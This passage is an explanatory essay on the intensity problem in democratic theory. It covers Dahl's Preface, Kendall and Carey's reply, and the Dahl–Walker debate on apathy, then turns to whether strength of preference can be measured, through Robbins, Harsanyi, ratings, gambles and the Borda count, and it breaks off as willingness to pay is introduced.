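# The intensity problem of majority rule and the ethics of counting strong preferences

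## What is the intensity problem?

The intensity problem in democratic theory is the question of what should happen when a majority that hardly cares about an issue disagrees with a minority that cares a great deal. Majority rule counts how many people prefer an option and ignores how strongly they prefer it, so the majority can override the minority. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the problem its modern form in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), but the worry is older. Balinski and Laraki (2015) write in *Majority Measures* that it has bothered theorists for centuries, and they cite a memoir on elections from 1797.

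Suppose 100 residents of a town vote on a measure that would benefit 60 of them by 1 unit each and harm the other 40 by 3 units each. Everyone votes in their own interest, so the measure passes by 60 to 40, even though the losers lose 120 units in total and the winners gain only 60.

Posner and Weyl describe a more familiar version in *Voting Squared* (2015). A community has to decide whether to spend tax money on a park. Slightly fewer than half of the residents, including older people and parents of small children, would use it a lot. The rest would slightly prefer to keep the money, and they can block the park even if the minority would gain more than the majority would lose. The problem has the same structure as in the town example, although here the majority withholds a benefit rather than imposing a burden.

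Dahl asked whether the majority principle still makes sense when a minority prefers its alternative "much more passionately" than the majority prefers the opposite one. He supposed that if anything in modern politics matched the tyranny James Madison feared when he helped design the United States constitution, it was this situation. He also asked whether anyone could write voting rules that would prevent an apathetic majority from overriding a minority with strong preferences.

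Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with a much smaller example. Two couples, the Joneses and the Smiths, are deciding what to do after dinner. They could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music, or sit and chat. Three of them have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith cares enormously. He wants to sit and chat, because he is too tired to concentrate on bridge and listened to chamber music all afternoon while he worked. He would go along with anything else only grudgingly. If the other three agree on bridge, it wins a show of hands three to one.

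### What the tally leaves out

Under majority rule, each person has one vote between two options, and the option with more votes wins. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, defines the procedure in much the same way but calls it "majority decision". He follows Hannah Arendt, who reserved "majority rule" for a majority that goes on to liquidate its opponents. Most writers on intensity use "majority rule" for the voting procedure itself.

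The intensity problem arises even with two options, where majority rule gives a clear answer and the complaint is that the answer may be a bad one. This separates it from the problem of circular majorities, which requires at least three options. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so that it is unclear what "the majority" wants.

A vote between two options collects ordinal information, which gives only the order of a person's preferences. Cardinal information also shows how much the person prefers one option to another. Balinski and Laraki quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who drew a comparison with the early study of heat. People could feel that one body was warmer than another, but had no useful way to express how much warmer. Thermometers made this possible, because a rise of one degree means the same thing anywhere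 on the scale.

Information is not cardinal just because it is expressed in numbers. Diving judges award marks from 0 to 10 in half points, and Balinski and Laraki point out that moving from 5 to 5½ is easy for a diver, while moving from 9½ to 10 is very difficult. The marks rank the dives, but equal differences between marks do not represent equal differences in quality.

Total welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, measured on a common scale. In the town, it is 60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60. Calculating it requires cardinal information about every resident. It also requires comparisons between residents, because it treats one person's loss of 3 as three times the size of another person's gain of 1. Economists and philosophers dispute whether anyone can establish such comparisons, but the example assumes them.

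A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how strongly residents feel. Let *u* be the amount by which a resident prefers having the measure to not having it, so that *u* is positive for supporters and negative for opponents. The intensity of the preference is the size of *u*, ignoring its sign. A resident votes yes whenever *u* is above zero, whether it is 0.01 or 100. Majority rule therefore counts only the signs, while total welfare is the sum of the values themselves. Two towns with the same number of residents for and against will produce the same vote count, however much the strength of feeling differs between them.

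| Town | Gain to each of the 60 | Loss to each of the 40 | Vote | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal feeling | 1 | 1 | 60 to 40 | +20 |
| Intense minority | 1 | 3 | 60 to 40 | −60 |
| Intense majority | 3 | 1 | 60 to 40 | +140 |

Someone who sees only the tally cannot tell which of these towns it came from. A recount would not help, and neither would a higher turnout, because no voter ever wrote the missing information on a ballot. (With a 60 to 40 split, the total turns negative once the average loss is more than one and a half times the average gain.)

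A lopsided result doesn't show how strongly voters feel either. Jacques Chirac took 19.9% of the vote in the first round of the 2002 French presidential election and 82% in the second, against the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. Balinski and Laraki remark that the 82% in no way measured Chirac's support in the country. Voters who admired him and voters who could barely stand him cast the same ballot. Some of the reluctant voters may still have had a very intense preference, because intensity here means the size of the gap between two options, and a person can dislike both candidates but think one of them far worse.

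Balinski and Laraki also built a larger version of the town from real polling data. Ten days before the first round of the 2012 presidential election, a national poll asked French voters to grade the candidates on a seven-step scale from "Outstanding" to "Reject". François Hollande's grades were clearly better overall than Nicolas Sarkozy's. Balinski and Laraki kept both sets of grades and changed only which voter had given which. In their arrangement, 54.3% of voters put Sarkozy ahead, nearly always by a single step, and 31.5% put Hollande ahead, mostly by three steps or more. Sarkozy would win that vote comfortably. They call the arrangement unrealistic, and Hollande won the actual run-off with 51.6%, but such a result is possible under the rules of a two-candidate election.

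### Stakes, certainty, conviction and loudness

Intensity of preference is how much a person prefers one option to another, as distinct from which one they prefer. "She feels strongly about it" can mean this, but it can also mean several other things, and arguments about the intensity problem often go wrong by switching between these meanings.

Stakes are how much a decision affects a person's interests, whether or not the person feels strongly about it. The difference between stakes and intensity is hard to see in the town example, because the residents are assumed to know what the measure will do to them and to care in proportion. Suppose one of the 40 has not heard that the measure will close the clinic she depends on. She has a great deal at stake but only a faint preference. Her neighbour, who never uses the clinic and would lose nothing, is furious about the measure.

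In *Majority Rule Revisited*, George Carey (1972) describes a vote in which people have unequal stakes. Five survivors of a shipwreck are on a raft with food and water for five days, and they must decide whether to sail north or south. One is 75 and in very poor health. Another is 21 and vigorous, so the right choice has enormous consequences for him. Should his vote count for more? Carey notes that anyone who says yes may have to give a 12-year-old's vote even more weight. These stakes are separate from the strength of anyone's feelings, since the old man may want to be rescued just as badly as the young one. Carey thinks majority rule is easiest to defend when a decision affects everyone equally, which almost never happens in real politics.

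The raft example also shows the difference between intensity and certainty. All five men want to be rescued and disagree only about the direction. If one is sure that north is right while the other four lean towards south, he has a firmer belief about a matter of fact, and he may be mistaken, but his desire to be rescued is no stronger than theirs. Jones makes this distinction in *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988). He argues that some decisions call for a judgement rather than a preference, and that some apparent conflicts between wants come from different beliefs about whether a policy will work. He questions whether the strength of a belief should affect the outcome in the way that the strength of a want perhaps should.

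Jones extends the doubt to beliefs about whether a policy is proper, and so to moral convictions. A landowner who would profit from the town's measure might vote against it because she thinks it unjust to her tenants. Her conviction conflicts with her interest, and the size of the profit she gives up doesn't show how right she is. Kendall and Carey give the bleaker example of a man with his month's pay in his pocket who wishes above everything to disappear and start again somewhere else. His family drives him to despair, but he goes home to them because he thinks it his duty. Some social scientists would say that he must prefer going home, since that is what he does. Kendall and Carey think this usage has lost touch with common sense. It matters for the intensity problem because, if "preference" is used this broadly, every firm conviction counts as a strong preference, and a rule that gives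 weight to strong preferences will give weight to convictions too.

Loudness is the easiest of the four to observe, so it is tempting to use it as a substitute for the others. The political scientist Seth Hill argues that candidates learn how intensely voters feel from actions that require some sacrifice, such as emails, personal contacts and campaign contributions. In their review of Hill's *Frustrated Majorities*, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) ask whether a contribution is as great a sacrifice as an email, and what to conclude about people who cannot make such sacrifices. A nurse who works nights may have the most to lose from the town's measure and care the most about it, yet never get to a public meeting, while a retired man with free evenings may speak at every one, whatever the subject. The reviewers add that intensity differs from salience, which is an issue's importance relative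 to others. A voter can feel strongly about abortion and still choose a candidate based on the economy.

A respondent who answers "strongly agree" in an opinion survey may want the policy badly, be very sure that it will work, or think it a matter of principle, and the answer does not show which. Kendall and Carey doubted that such surveys measure intensity in any sense that would help a political system deal with it.

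### The moral question and the stability question

Kendall and Carey ask which choice for Mr. Smith's evening is the "correct" one and which is most likely to keep the four on good terms. They say some theorists find both questions easy and answer both by saying that Smith should have his way, because this is fairer to him and less likely to end in a quarrel. Kendall and Carey themselves reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense.

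Both replies may favour Smith, but for different reasons. His tiredness is a reason to indulge him out of fairness. The prospect of his sulking is a different kind of reason, and it would apply equally to a bad-tempered guest with no good grounds for getting his way.

In the town, the moral question is whether the 40 ought to win, given that they lose 120 so that the others can gain 60. People answer it by arguing about fairness, equality and welfare. The stability question is whether the town endangers itself by ignoring the 40, who might stop cooperating, refuse to pay their taxes, move away or riot. The figures in the example are not enough to predict this. It would help to know whether the 40 are organised, whether they have also lost the last ten votes, and whether they expect to win any in future.

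In *Majority Rule*, an encyclopedia article of the 1960s, the political theorist J. Roland Pennock separates the question of fairness from the practical danger of overriding intense preferences. He reports the complaints that majority rule takes no account of intensity and that it is unfair to minorities. Then, "quite apart from the equality principle", he warns that overriding a large minority whose feelings are intense may threaten the basic consensus that a political system rests on. His example is racial segregation in American public schools. He thought the minority opposed to complete integration felt so strongly that any attempt to compel it put law and order at risk. A reader can accept that forecast and still deny that the segregationists had any claim to get their way.

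Conversely, suppose the 40 residents are poor, live scattered across the town and have never caused any trouble. The majority can safely ignore them, but they still have whatever moral claim they had before.

Writers on the subject do shift between the ethical question and the question of stability, and Kendall and Carey accuse Dahl of this. Dahl had granted that a person who normally accepts majority rule might find it intolerable when a bare minority feels far more strongly than a bare majority. They complain that he offered no ethical justification for this exception and appealed to stability instead.

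## How did Dahl and his critics answer it?

Dahl came to the intensity problem by criticising James Madison's account of how to protect minorities. As Dahl (2013) reconstructs it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition*, a reissue of the 1956 book, that account starts from the claim that any group will tyrannise over others unless some outside check restrains it. Tyranny here means severely depriving someone of a natural right. Dahl objects that Madison and his contemporaries never agreed on which rights were natural, or on how far a government could limit them before it became tyrannical. So the theory gives no test for when a majority has gone too far. Intensity seemed to offer one, because a modern Madison could set natural rights aside and ask whether the losers care much more than the winners.

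John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina senator who defended slavery, had proposed a more drastic remedy than Madison's. Under his "concurrent majority", a law needs the consent of each major interest in the country as well as a majority of the whole. Each interest can therefore veto a law, however strongly or weakly its members feel about it. Calhoun offered no veto to the people his constituents held as slaves.

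### How opinion can divide

In his fourth chapter, Dahl compares several ways that preferences and their strength can be distributed across a population. The town of 100 residents from the earlier example can stand in for his country.

Suppose first that 90 residents want the measure. Majority rule causes little trouble because few people object, though the 10 who do may be furious. Next, suppose the town splits 55 to 45 but most people stand close to the middle. The losers are disappointed but can live with the result. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, reports that Dahl thought democracy was compatible with opinion that has a single peak like this, because most citizens will find the decisions acceptable.

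Now suppose that the two halves of the town want opposite things and both care intensely. Whichever side wins, the other finds the outcome intolerable. Dahl thought democracy could not cope with this pattern, and his example was the American Civil War. In a chapter on the secession crisis, Grodzins and Moss note that almost no one seriously disputed the result of the 1860 election. Abraham Lincoln had won a plurality of the popular vote and a majority of the Electoral College, and the southern states that seceded rejected a result they knew to be lawful. This helps Dahl's case because it shows that a procedure can produce a clear winner without giving the losers a reason to accept him. The picture of two equal camps fits the facts less well, since Lincoln won less than half of the popular vote. Some four million enslaved people also had more at stake than anyone but could not vote, so any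 chart of opinion that leaves them out misrepresents where the most intense preferences lay.

The last pattern is the intensity problem, with 60 residents mildly in favour and 40 strongly against. Americans often credit their constitution with handling this case by letting the minority prevail, and Dahl set out to check whether it does.

Dahl first had to ask how anyone could tell an intense minority from a mild one. He doubted that the strength of people's feelings could be observed directly. Only the person who has a feeling experiences it, so everyone else has to infer it from conduct, such as voting, arguing or giving money. This difficulty is worse in designing a constitution than in psychology, because a rule that gave extra weight to strong feelings would also give people a reason to exaggerate them.

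### The Senate and the Supreme Court

Each American state elects two senators, however many people live in it. In 1956 there were 48 states, so senators from 25 of them could form a majority while representing well under half of the population. Defenders say this protects minorities, and it does protect some.

But equal representation in the Senate protects people according to where they live. For it to solve the intensity problem, residents of thinly populated states would have to care more on one issue after another, and there is no reason to expect this. If the 40 intense opponents of a measure are scattered across the country, the Senate gives them no extra weight. If they live mostly in large states, it gives them less weight than a plain head count would. And a small-state minority with a faint preference gets the same extra weight as one with an intense preference. The Senate can even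 favor one intense minority over another. Southern senators held up civil rights bills for decades, which served white southerners who felt strongly about segregation at the expense of Black southerners who had every reason to feel at least as strongly.

The Supreme Court looks more promising, because its members don't have to win elections and can strike down a law that a majority supports. Von der Muhll (1977), in *Robert A. Dahl and the Study of Contemporary Democracy*, reports that Dahl examined what happened when the Court opposed Congress and found that it had not effectively protected minorities from majority tyranny. It had instead followed election results, at least in most cases where the majority in Congress was intense and persistent. Presidents choose the justices and the Senate confirms them, so a majority that lasts long enough can change the Court.

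That finding concerns majorities that are intense and persistent, but the majority in the intensity problem hardly cares. It might let an adverse ruling stand, and the Court would then have protected the minority. The historical record therefore shows that the Court rarely holds out against a determined majority, but it provides much less evidence about how the Court fares against an indifferent one.

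A second reason to doubt that judges can solve the problem doesn't depend on the record. Judges ask whether a law violates the constitution, not which side cares more. The parents and pensioners who want a park have no constitutional right to one, so a court has no grounds to act on their preference, however strong. Von der Muhll makes a different objection, that Dahl treats judicial decisions too much as a matter of who gets what. On this view, Dahl overlooks the Court's role as a teacher and the importance of its reasons as well as its results.

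Dahl concluded on page 119 that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." The two tests do not establish so strong a claim. They show that two American institutions distribute protection by criteria other than intensity, but neither test covers a rule designed to take intensity into account, such as one that makes people pay for extra votes. The doubt about observing intensity supports his conclusion more strongly, since every such rule has to infer how much people care from their conduct.

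### What Dahl relied on instead

If constitutional rules don't protect intense minorities, something else must explain why American democracy survived. Dahl found the explanation in society. According to Wikisum's summary of his argument, most citizens and their representatives share a consensus on basic values. By the time a policy comes up for decision, this consensus has already ruled out the options that large numbers of people would find intolerable, so politicians argue over what is left. Dahl thought that crediting the constitution with keeping the United States democratic reversed cause and effect. He found it more plausible that the constitution had survived because the society was democratic.

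Within the consensus, Dahl relied on bargaining. He set eight demanding conditions for full democracy and judged that no organisation of any size was ever likely to meet them. He used the name "polyarchies" for actual democracies, meaning political systems that met the conditions to a relatively high degree. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, explains that such a system differs from majority rule because elections and constant competition between politicians increase the number and variety of minorities whose preferences leaders have to take into account. Polyarchy is government by "minorities", in the plural, rather than by a single minority as in a dictatorship.

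In the town, this would mean that the 40 opponents could prevail without winning the vote. They could lobby the committee that drafts the measure, then the mayor, then whichever party needs their support at the next election. The 60 supporters hardly care, so few of them would turn up at each stage to support it. Dahl thought that any active and legitimate group in the United States was very likely to make itself heard effectively at some stage of a decision.

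Both adjectives exclude people, because a group that cannot organise is not active and a group that others refuse to deal with is not legitimate in the relevant sense. The consensus, too, protects only a minority whose deepest concerns most citizens already respect. If it has ruled out the one option that a minority cares about, that minority loses before anyone votes. Suppose everyone in the town except the tenants assumes that the council should never interfere with rents. Rent control will not come up, even if the tenants want it more than anyone else wants anything.

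A later handbook chapter, *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, finds some irony in Dahl's position. He rejected Madison's mechanisms, but his defence of polyarchy shares Madison's aim of ensuring that no one has unchecked power to decide.

### Kendall and Carey's reply

Kendall and Carey agreed with Dahl that a sound political system has to cope with intense minorities, but they thought the American system was already designed to do so. They wanted a system to let each side anticipate correctly how the other would react. If the majority can see that a measure will make the minority stop cooperating, it can soften the measure or drop it. The minority can likewise moderate its demands if it sees how far the majority will compromise.

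Kendall and Carey thought ordinary voters could not be expected to predict how a result would affect other people's willingness to cooperate, since elections did not even let them express their own real preferences. They thought this work fell to representatives. They quoted the writer James Burnham's description of members of Congress spending their days on letters and chats with constituents, lunches with experts, cocktails with lobbyists, and trips around the country. Kendall and Carey believed that legislators got a sense of what different groups would put up with through these activities, which reformers saw as wasted time. They distrusted reforms that would bring American institutions closer to direct rule by a national majority.

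Madison had hoped for something similar from representation, though the danger he had in mind was slim but intense majorities. According to an essay in the journal Starting Points, his unsent 1833 letter on majority rule contains the idea that representation softens their effects.

Kendall and Carey also give the mild majority a different role. They observe that most Americans neither know nor care much about major policy issues. People who want a change and people who resist it therefore argue their cases before something like a jury of people the issue doesn't affect. This makes apathy useful, because an uncommitted audience is open to persuasion. But in a real trial, a judge makes sure the jurors hear both sides. Nobody does this in politics, and a minority without money or newspapers may never get to present its case. The 60 residents in the town aren't disinterested jurors either, because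 each of them gains something from the measure.

Does any of this answer the moral question? Kendall and Carey were well aware that others had dodged it. They pick out Henry Mayo, who wrote in 1960 that, if one insists on putting the question in such artificial terms, then yes, a bare majority of the lukewarm should overrule passionate dissenters. Mayo's only defence, they point out, was that the situation would not arise, except possibly with "alienated or permanent" minorities. (Those are the minorities with the most reason to ask.)

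Their own brief moral argument is that a system that ignores intensity loses some of the cooperation it could have had in pursuing its objectives. If those objectives are good, the system defeats itself and is to that extent bad. Because this argument depends entirely on cooperation, it gives the majority a reason to listen to people who can withhold their cooperation, but no reason to listen to a minority that the town can safely ignore.

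It also works for minorities with a terrible cause, as Kendall and Carey's treatment of the Civil War shows. They disagree with the many people who regard the war as the great failure of the American political system. They quote Calhoun's last speech to the Senate, in 1850, in which he warned that agitation over slavery would end in disunion if nothing stopped it. They argue that a well-constructed system can only provide the means for correct anticipations, and they give this one "an A+" because it did.

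That grade is hard to accept even as an answer to the stability question, because a system can receive the highest grade while the country falls apart, as long as the participants saw it coming. It is a worse answer to the moral question. Calhoun was telling northern senators what slaveholders would do if they did not get their way. Enslaved people could make no comparable threat in the Senate, and senators did not have to anticipate their reaction in the same way. A compromise that kept the peace by preserving slavery would have counted as a success of mutual anticipation. Kendall and Carey say that intensity alone earns no "green light", but a politician who tries to avoid trouble will make concessions to whoever can cause the most of it. Their system therefore lets strong preferences affect the outcome without explaining which ones should.

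### Does apathy mean consent?

Dahl's bargaining and Kendall and Carey's jury both rely on the assumption that people who stay out of politics don't care very much. Walker (1966) attacked this assumption in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*. He grouped Dahl with other political scientists who, he thought, had come to treat the passivity of ordinary citizens as a support for democracy. In their theory, leaders compete for votes and run the country between elections, while widespread apathy keeps disagreements from drawing in many people.

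Walker accepted that many Americans were apathetic but asked why. They might be satisfied, but they might also feel inadequate, lack any organisation that could encourage them, or have good reason to fear what would happen if they took part. His main example was Black Americans. He argued that reading their withdrawal from politics as contentment meant overlooking the system of violent repression that had long kept them out. He also cited a study that found higher voter turnout in the nineteenth century, when Americans were much less educated. If turnout can change that much, apathy is unlikely to be a fixed trait of the average citizen.

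On the opposing side, Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who studied power in American cities, had warned against assuming that quiet citizens have grievances they never express. An observer who assumes this may be attributing middle-class values to poor people. The warning is fair, since anyone can claim that the silent majority secretly agrees with them.

Whether Dahl or his critics are right matters a great deal for the intensity problem, because an observer may mistake silence for a weak preference. In Mississippi in the 1950s, white and Black residents both had strong preferences about segregation, but Black residents risked violence by acting on theirs. An observer could have concluded that politically active white citizens cared intensely and Black residents cared rather little. Giving extra weight to whoever showed the most intensity would have made Black residents' situation worse.

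Sometimes we can find out by removing the obstacle and seeing what people do. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965 sent federal examiners into the South, the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote in Mississippi rose from under a tenth to more than half in about two years, too fast for a change in preferences to explain it. Polsby's caution still applies where there is no obvious obstacle to remove.

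Dahl (1966), in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*, replied with some irritation in the same issue of the journal. He denied that the writers on Walker's list shared a theory, and he disliked being called an elitist. Above all, he accused Walker of confusing description with prescription. Surveys had found that a large fraction of adults took almost no part in politics, and a political scientist who tries to explain how the system works anyway is not recommending it. Dahl thought American rates of participation were "deplorably low" and wanted them to rise, especially among the groups that took part least. He agreed that the poor and Black Americans faced obstacles that should be removed.

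He added that more participation is not always better. Voting rose quickly in the last years of the Weimar Republic, and the republic ended in Nazi rule.

Dahl also disputed Walker's suggestion that low turnout might go with high rates of crime or suicide because people would express frustrations in other ways if they had no outlet in politics. He had the political scientist Edward Tufte check the figures for suicide. Across the states, suicide was slightly more common where turnout was higher, with correlations of 0.24 for presidential elections and 0.34 for the elections in between. Mississippi had the lowest turnout in the country and the second lowest suicide rate. These figures refute the speculation about suicide, at least at the state level, but they don't bear on Walker's main argument. Mississippi was also among the states that had done most to stop people from voting.

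Dahl and Walker disagreed less about whether inactivity shows consent than their tone suggests. In a footnote, Dahl quotes a 1953 book he wrote with the economist Charles Lindblom. They argued there that inactivity does not by itself show a failure of democracy, as long as citizens have a roughly equal opportunity to act when they want to. They meant realistic opportunity, which depends on income, wealth and education as well as legal rights. By that test, the inactivity of Black Mississippians was not evidence of consent, and Dahl could have said so to Walker directly.

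In the same footnote, the two authors wrote that if opportunities to act stay open to a representative part of the population, policies will rarely violate the intense, stable and fairly broad preferences of "the greater number" for much longer than the time between elections. That protects a majority with intense preferences but not a minority with them.

Von der Muhll found the exchange frustrating. He thought Walker dismissed survey evidence that people with extreme views were often non-voters. He found Dahl more convincing when Dahl said he favoured some kinds of participation than when Dahl used the footnote to prove that Walker's description had no foundation. Dahl's earlier *Preface* does give that description some support. In it, he suggested that poorer Americans tended to be both less active and more authoritarian, and that agreement on democratic norms would weaken if greater political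 activity brought authoritarian-minded people into politics. Krouse concludes that Dahl tacitly commends polyarchy in the book as the best system available, despite insisting that he was only describing it.

### How Dahl's view changed

Krouse argues that Dahl later broke with this position more sharply than he or his critics admitted. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions has a claim to take part in them, unless other considerations outweigh it. He applied the idea to large companies as well as to the state, and favoured letting workers govern their own firms. He also looked for ways to involve more citizens in public decisions, including neighbourhood government and selection by lot.

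This principle uses stakes only to decide who gets a vote. The vote of someone with a great deal to lose counts the same as the vote of someone with a little to lose, so the town's 40 opponents would still lose by 60 to 40.

Dahl's discussion of the workplace bears more closely on intensity. He admitted that many workers had no wish to help run their firms, but he thought they might become interested if they had the opportunity, because they might discover that taking part gave them a sense of competence and some control over their daily lives. A simple view of preferences would treat their indifference as reason enough not to offer them a role, but people may want something only weakly because they have never had the chance to form a stronger preference.

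Krouse thinks Dahl never fully reconciled this with the rest of his theory. If participation is only a means of getting the policies one already wants, it makes little sense to accept lower productivity in order to have more participation, as Dahl was willing to do for self-governing firms. The sacrifice makes sense if participation also develops people's abilities and judgement, as John Stuart Mill had believed and Dahl now sometimes said.

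By the end of the 1970s Dahl had added another requirement, "enlightened understanding," which meant that citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities to find out what their preferences are before they have to express them. The woman who has not heard that the town's measure will close her clinic has had no such opportunity. The town can learn very little from her weak preference about what she would want if she knew.

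## Can strength of preference be measured and compared?

The total for the town depends on interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person gains or loses more than another. So does any claim that a minority lost more from a majority's decision than the majority gained. Many economists have denied that evidence can ever support such comparisons.

### The rescaling argument

Economists describe a person's preferences with utility numbers, which are higher for options the person likes better. Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth must choose between a bus lane and parking spaces for their street. Maya and Tom want the bus lane, and Ruth wants parking.

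| | Bus lane, first scale | Parking, first scale | Bus lane, second scale | Parking, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Parking has the higher total on the first scale and the bus lane has the higher total on the second, only because Ruth's numbers on the second are a third of what they were on the first. She picks parking on either scale, and a coin toss between the two options lies halfway between them on both, so even her choices among gambles stay the same. Watching Ruth for longer would not show which scale is right, because multiplying all her numbers by any positive constant leaves every one of her choices unchanged.

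Choices can therefore show how one of Ruth's gaps compares with another of her own, but they set no exchange rate between her numbers and Maya's. Without an exchange rate, the totals mean no more than the sum of a price in pounds and a price in yen. (Adding a constant to all of Ruth's numbers does no harm, since it raises both totals equally.)

The classic sceptic is the economist Lionel Robbins (1932), who attacked the popular argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one. Robbins accepted that each person values extra units of a good less as he gets more of them, but denied that this lets us compare two people's satisfaction. To find out whether a man prefers one thing to another, we can ask him or watch what he does. But Robbins thought no test could settle whether the man gets more satisfaction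 from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, since each can look only into his own mind and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an "inferior" caste. He wrote that we could call this claim hateful but could not show that it was false.

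The rescaling argument shows only that choices are not enough to compare the strength of people's preferences. Robbins went further and ruled out all other evidence too. By his standard, nobody could establish that a patient who has surgery without anaesthetic suffers more than someone with an itch. Doctors routinely make such judgements from injuries, facial expressions, physiology and what patients tell them. This evidence is imperfect, like most evidence about other people's minds.

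Robbins observed that we compare people's satisfactions every day, and he didn't want us to stop. He also noted that Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He was willing to accept this as an ethical assumption, as long as nobody presented it as a scientific finding. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

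### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The best-known reply comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who asked how someone would judge a society without knowing which place in it would be hers. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he gives this observer "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". If she is rational about risk, she will prefer the arrangement that gives her the highest expected utility. In the town, the measure offers her a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 3, which comes to 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so she would reject it even though most residents want it. Her expected utility is total welfare divided by the number of residents, so the thought experiment gives a reason to care about the total.

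To get the 1 and the 3, the observer has to imagine having Ruth's tastes as well as Ruth's parking problem. Karni and Weymark (2024) explain in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi required the observer to accept Ruth's own ranking of gambles whenever she is certain to be Ruth, and Maya's whenever she is certain to be Maya. This gives her a separate scale for each woman, but it doesn't tell her whether being Ruth without parking is worse than being Maya without a bus lane, and two careful observers could disagree about that.

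Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need the observer. If individuals and society all rank gambles consistently, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though. Cutting Ruth's utilities to a third and tripling her weight would not change the social ranking, so choosing the weights still requires the missing exchange rate between people's utilities.

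### Ratings and gambles

The simplest way to find out how much people care is to ask them. Suppose Maya rates the bus lane 9 out of 10 and parking 5, while Ruth rates parking 10 and the bus lane 0. Ruth's gap is more than twice as large as Maya's. She may care more, or she may use the ends of the scale more freely than Maya does. A survey could ask both to rate the same reference event, such as a broken leg, but this would help only if a broken leg were equally bad for both. People who know that their ratings will count also have a reason to exaggerate.

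Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, cites experiments by Antoinette Baujard and colleagues in which people rated election candidates on numerical scales. Different scales did not lead to equivalent voting results, which is evidence that people's answers depend partly on the scale they are given. This doesn't show how differently two people use the same scale, which is harder to detect.

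An interviewer can use gambles to get numbers without asking for them directly. Suppose Maya likes the bus lane best, leaving the street alone second, and parking least. The interviewer offers her a choice between leaving the street alone for certain and a lottery between the bus lane and parking. He raises the chance of the bus lane until she is indifferent. If that happens at 80%, leaving the street alone scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 for parking to 1 for the bus lane. Karni and Weymark define strength of preference this way, as a change in the probability of getting one's best outcome.

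However, Maya may have said 80% because she dislikes taking chances. Her neighbour could feel exactly as she does about all three options but enjoy a gamble, and settle for 50%. Gerasimou notes that utility numbers taken from gambles mix the intensity of a preference with the person's attitude to risk. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a normative choice and that the arguments for it are contentious.

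### Positions in a ranking

Under the Borda count, voters only rank the options. With five options, a voter's favourite gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0 for the last. Some supporters treat the points as a rough measure of intensity. They reason that someone who puts three other options between A and B probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other.

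*Balancing Democracy* (Nitzan and Nitzan, 2024) gives an example with eleven voters and five options. Six voters rank the options x, t, z, v, y, and the other five rank them t, y, z, v, x. A majority of six to five prefers x to t. But the six rank t second, while the five rank x last, so under the Borda count t gets 38 points and x gets 24. The Borda count therefore ranks t above x, in line with the minority's preference, which seems to be stronger.

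The Borda count treats the gaps between adjacent ranks as equal, but they may not be. Suppose the six voters would keep their jobs under x and lose them under any other option. For them the gap between first and second place is enormous, and the remaining gaps are trivial. The five might think all the options are more or less fine. The Borda count would still give t, the six voters' second choice, only one point less than x on each of their ballots. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended equal gaps as the only reasonable general rule when nobody knows the real ones. But not knowing how large the gaps are is a poor reason to believe they are equal, and other sets of points would be just as easy to defend.

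The gaps also change when the list of options changes. Suppose seven councillors are ranking three sites for a clinic, A, B and C. Someone then adds site D, which is just like C but with worse drainage, so everyone ranks it immediately below C.

| Councillors | Ranking of three sites | Ranking of four sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, C, D, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, D, A, B |
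| Points | A 8, B 7, C 6 | C 13, B 12, A 11, D 6 |

Adding a site that nobody wants has reversed the order of the other three, although no councillor feels any differently about them. Something similar happened in Kiribati in 1991, when members of parliament used a version of the Borda count to choose the candidates for president. They ranked dummy candidates highly, which kept points from serious rivals, and two of the most popular contenders were eliminated.

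Nitzan and Nitzan compared the Borda count with majority rule by simulating 100,000 sets of voters' rankings. They penalized majority rule when it overrode an advantage in Borda score, and the Borda count when it overrode a majority. The Borda count's average penalty was between 1.1 and 3.1 times that of majority rule, depending on the number of voters and options. When they replaced the Borda count with plurality rule, which counts only voters' first choices, plurality did better than majority rule.

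We can learn little about real feelings from these results. The first comparison measures intensity in Borda points, which treat all gaps between adjacent choices as equal, and the second measures it in first places, which count only the gap between first and second choice. The simulations show how badly the rules violate each other's standards, but not which standard is closer to how much people care. With only two options, the Borda count gives each voter one point to award, so it gives the same result as majority rule and wouldn't help the town's 40 opponents.

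### Willingness to pay

Money seems to solve the problem of different scales, because a dollar is the same unit for everyone. It also discourages exaggeration if people have to pay. In *Ethical Considerations on Quadratic Voting*, Laurence and Sher (2017) test this idea against a proposal to let people buy votes.

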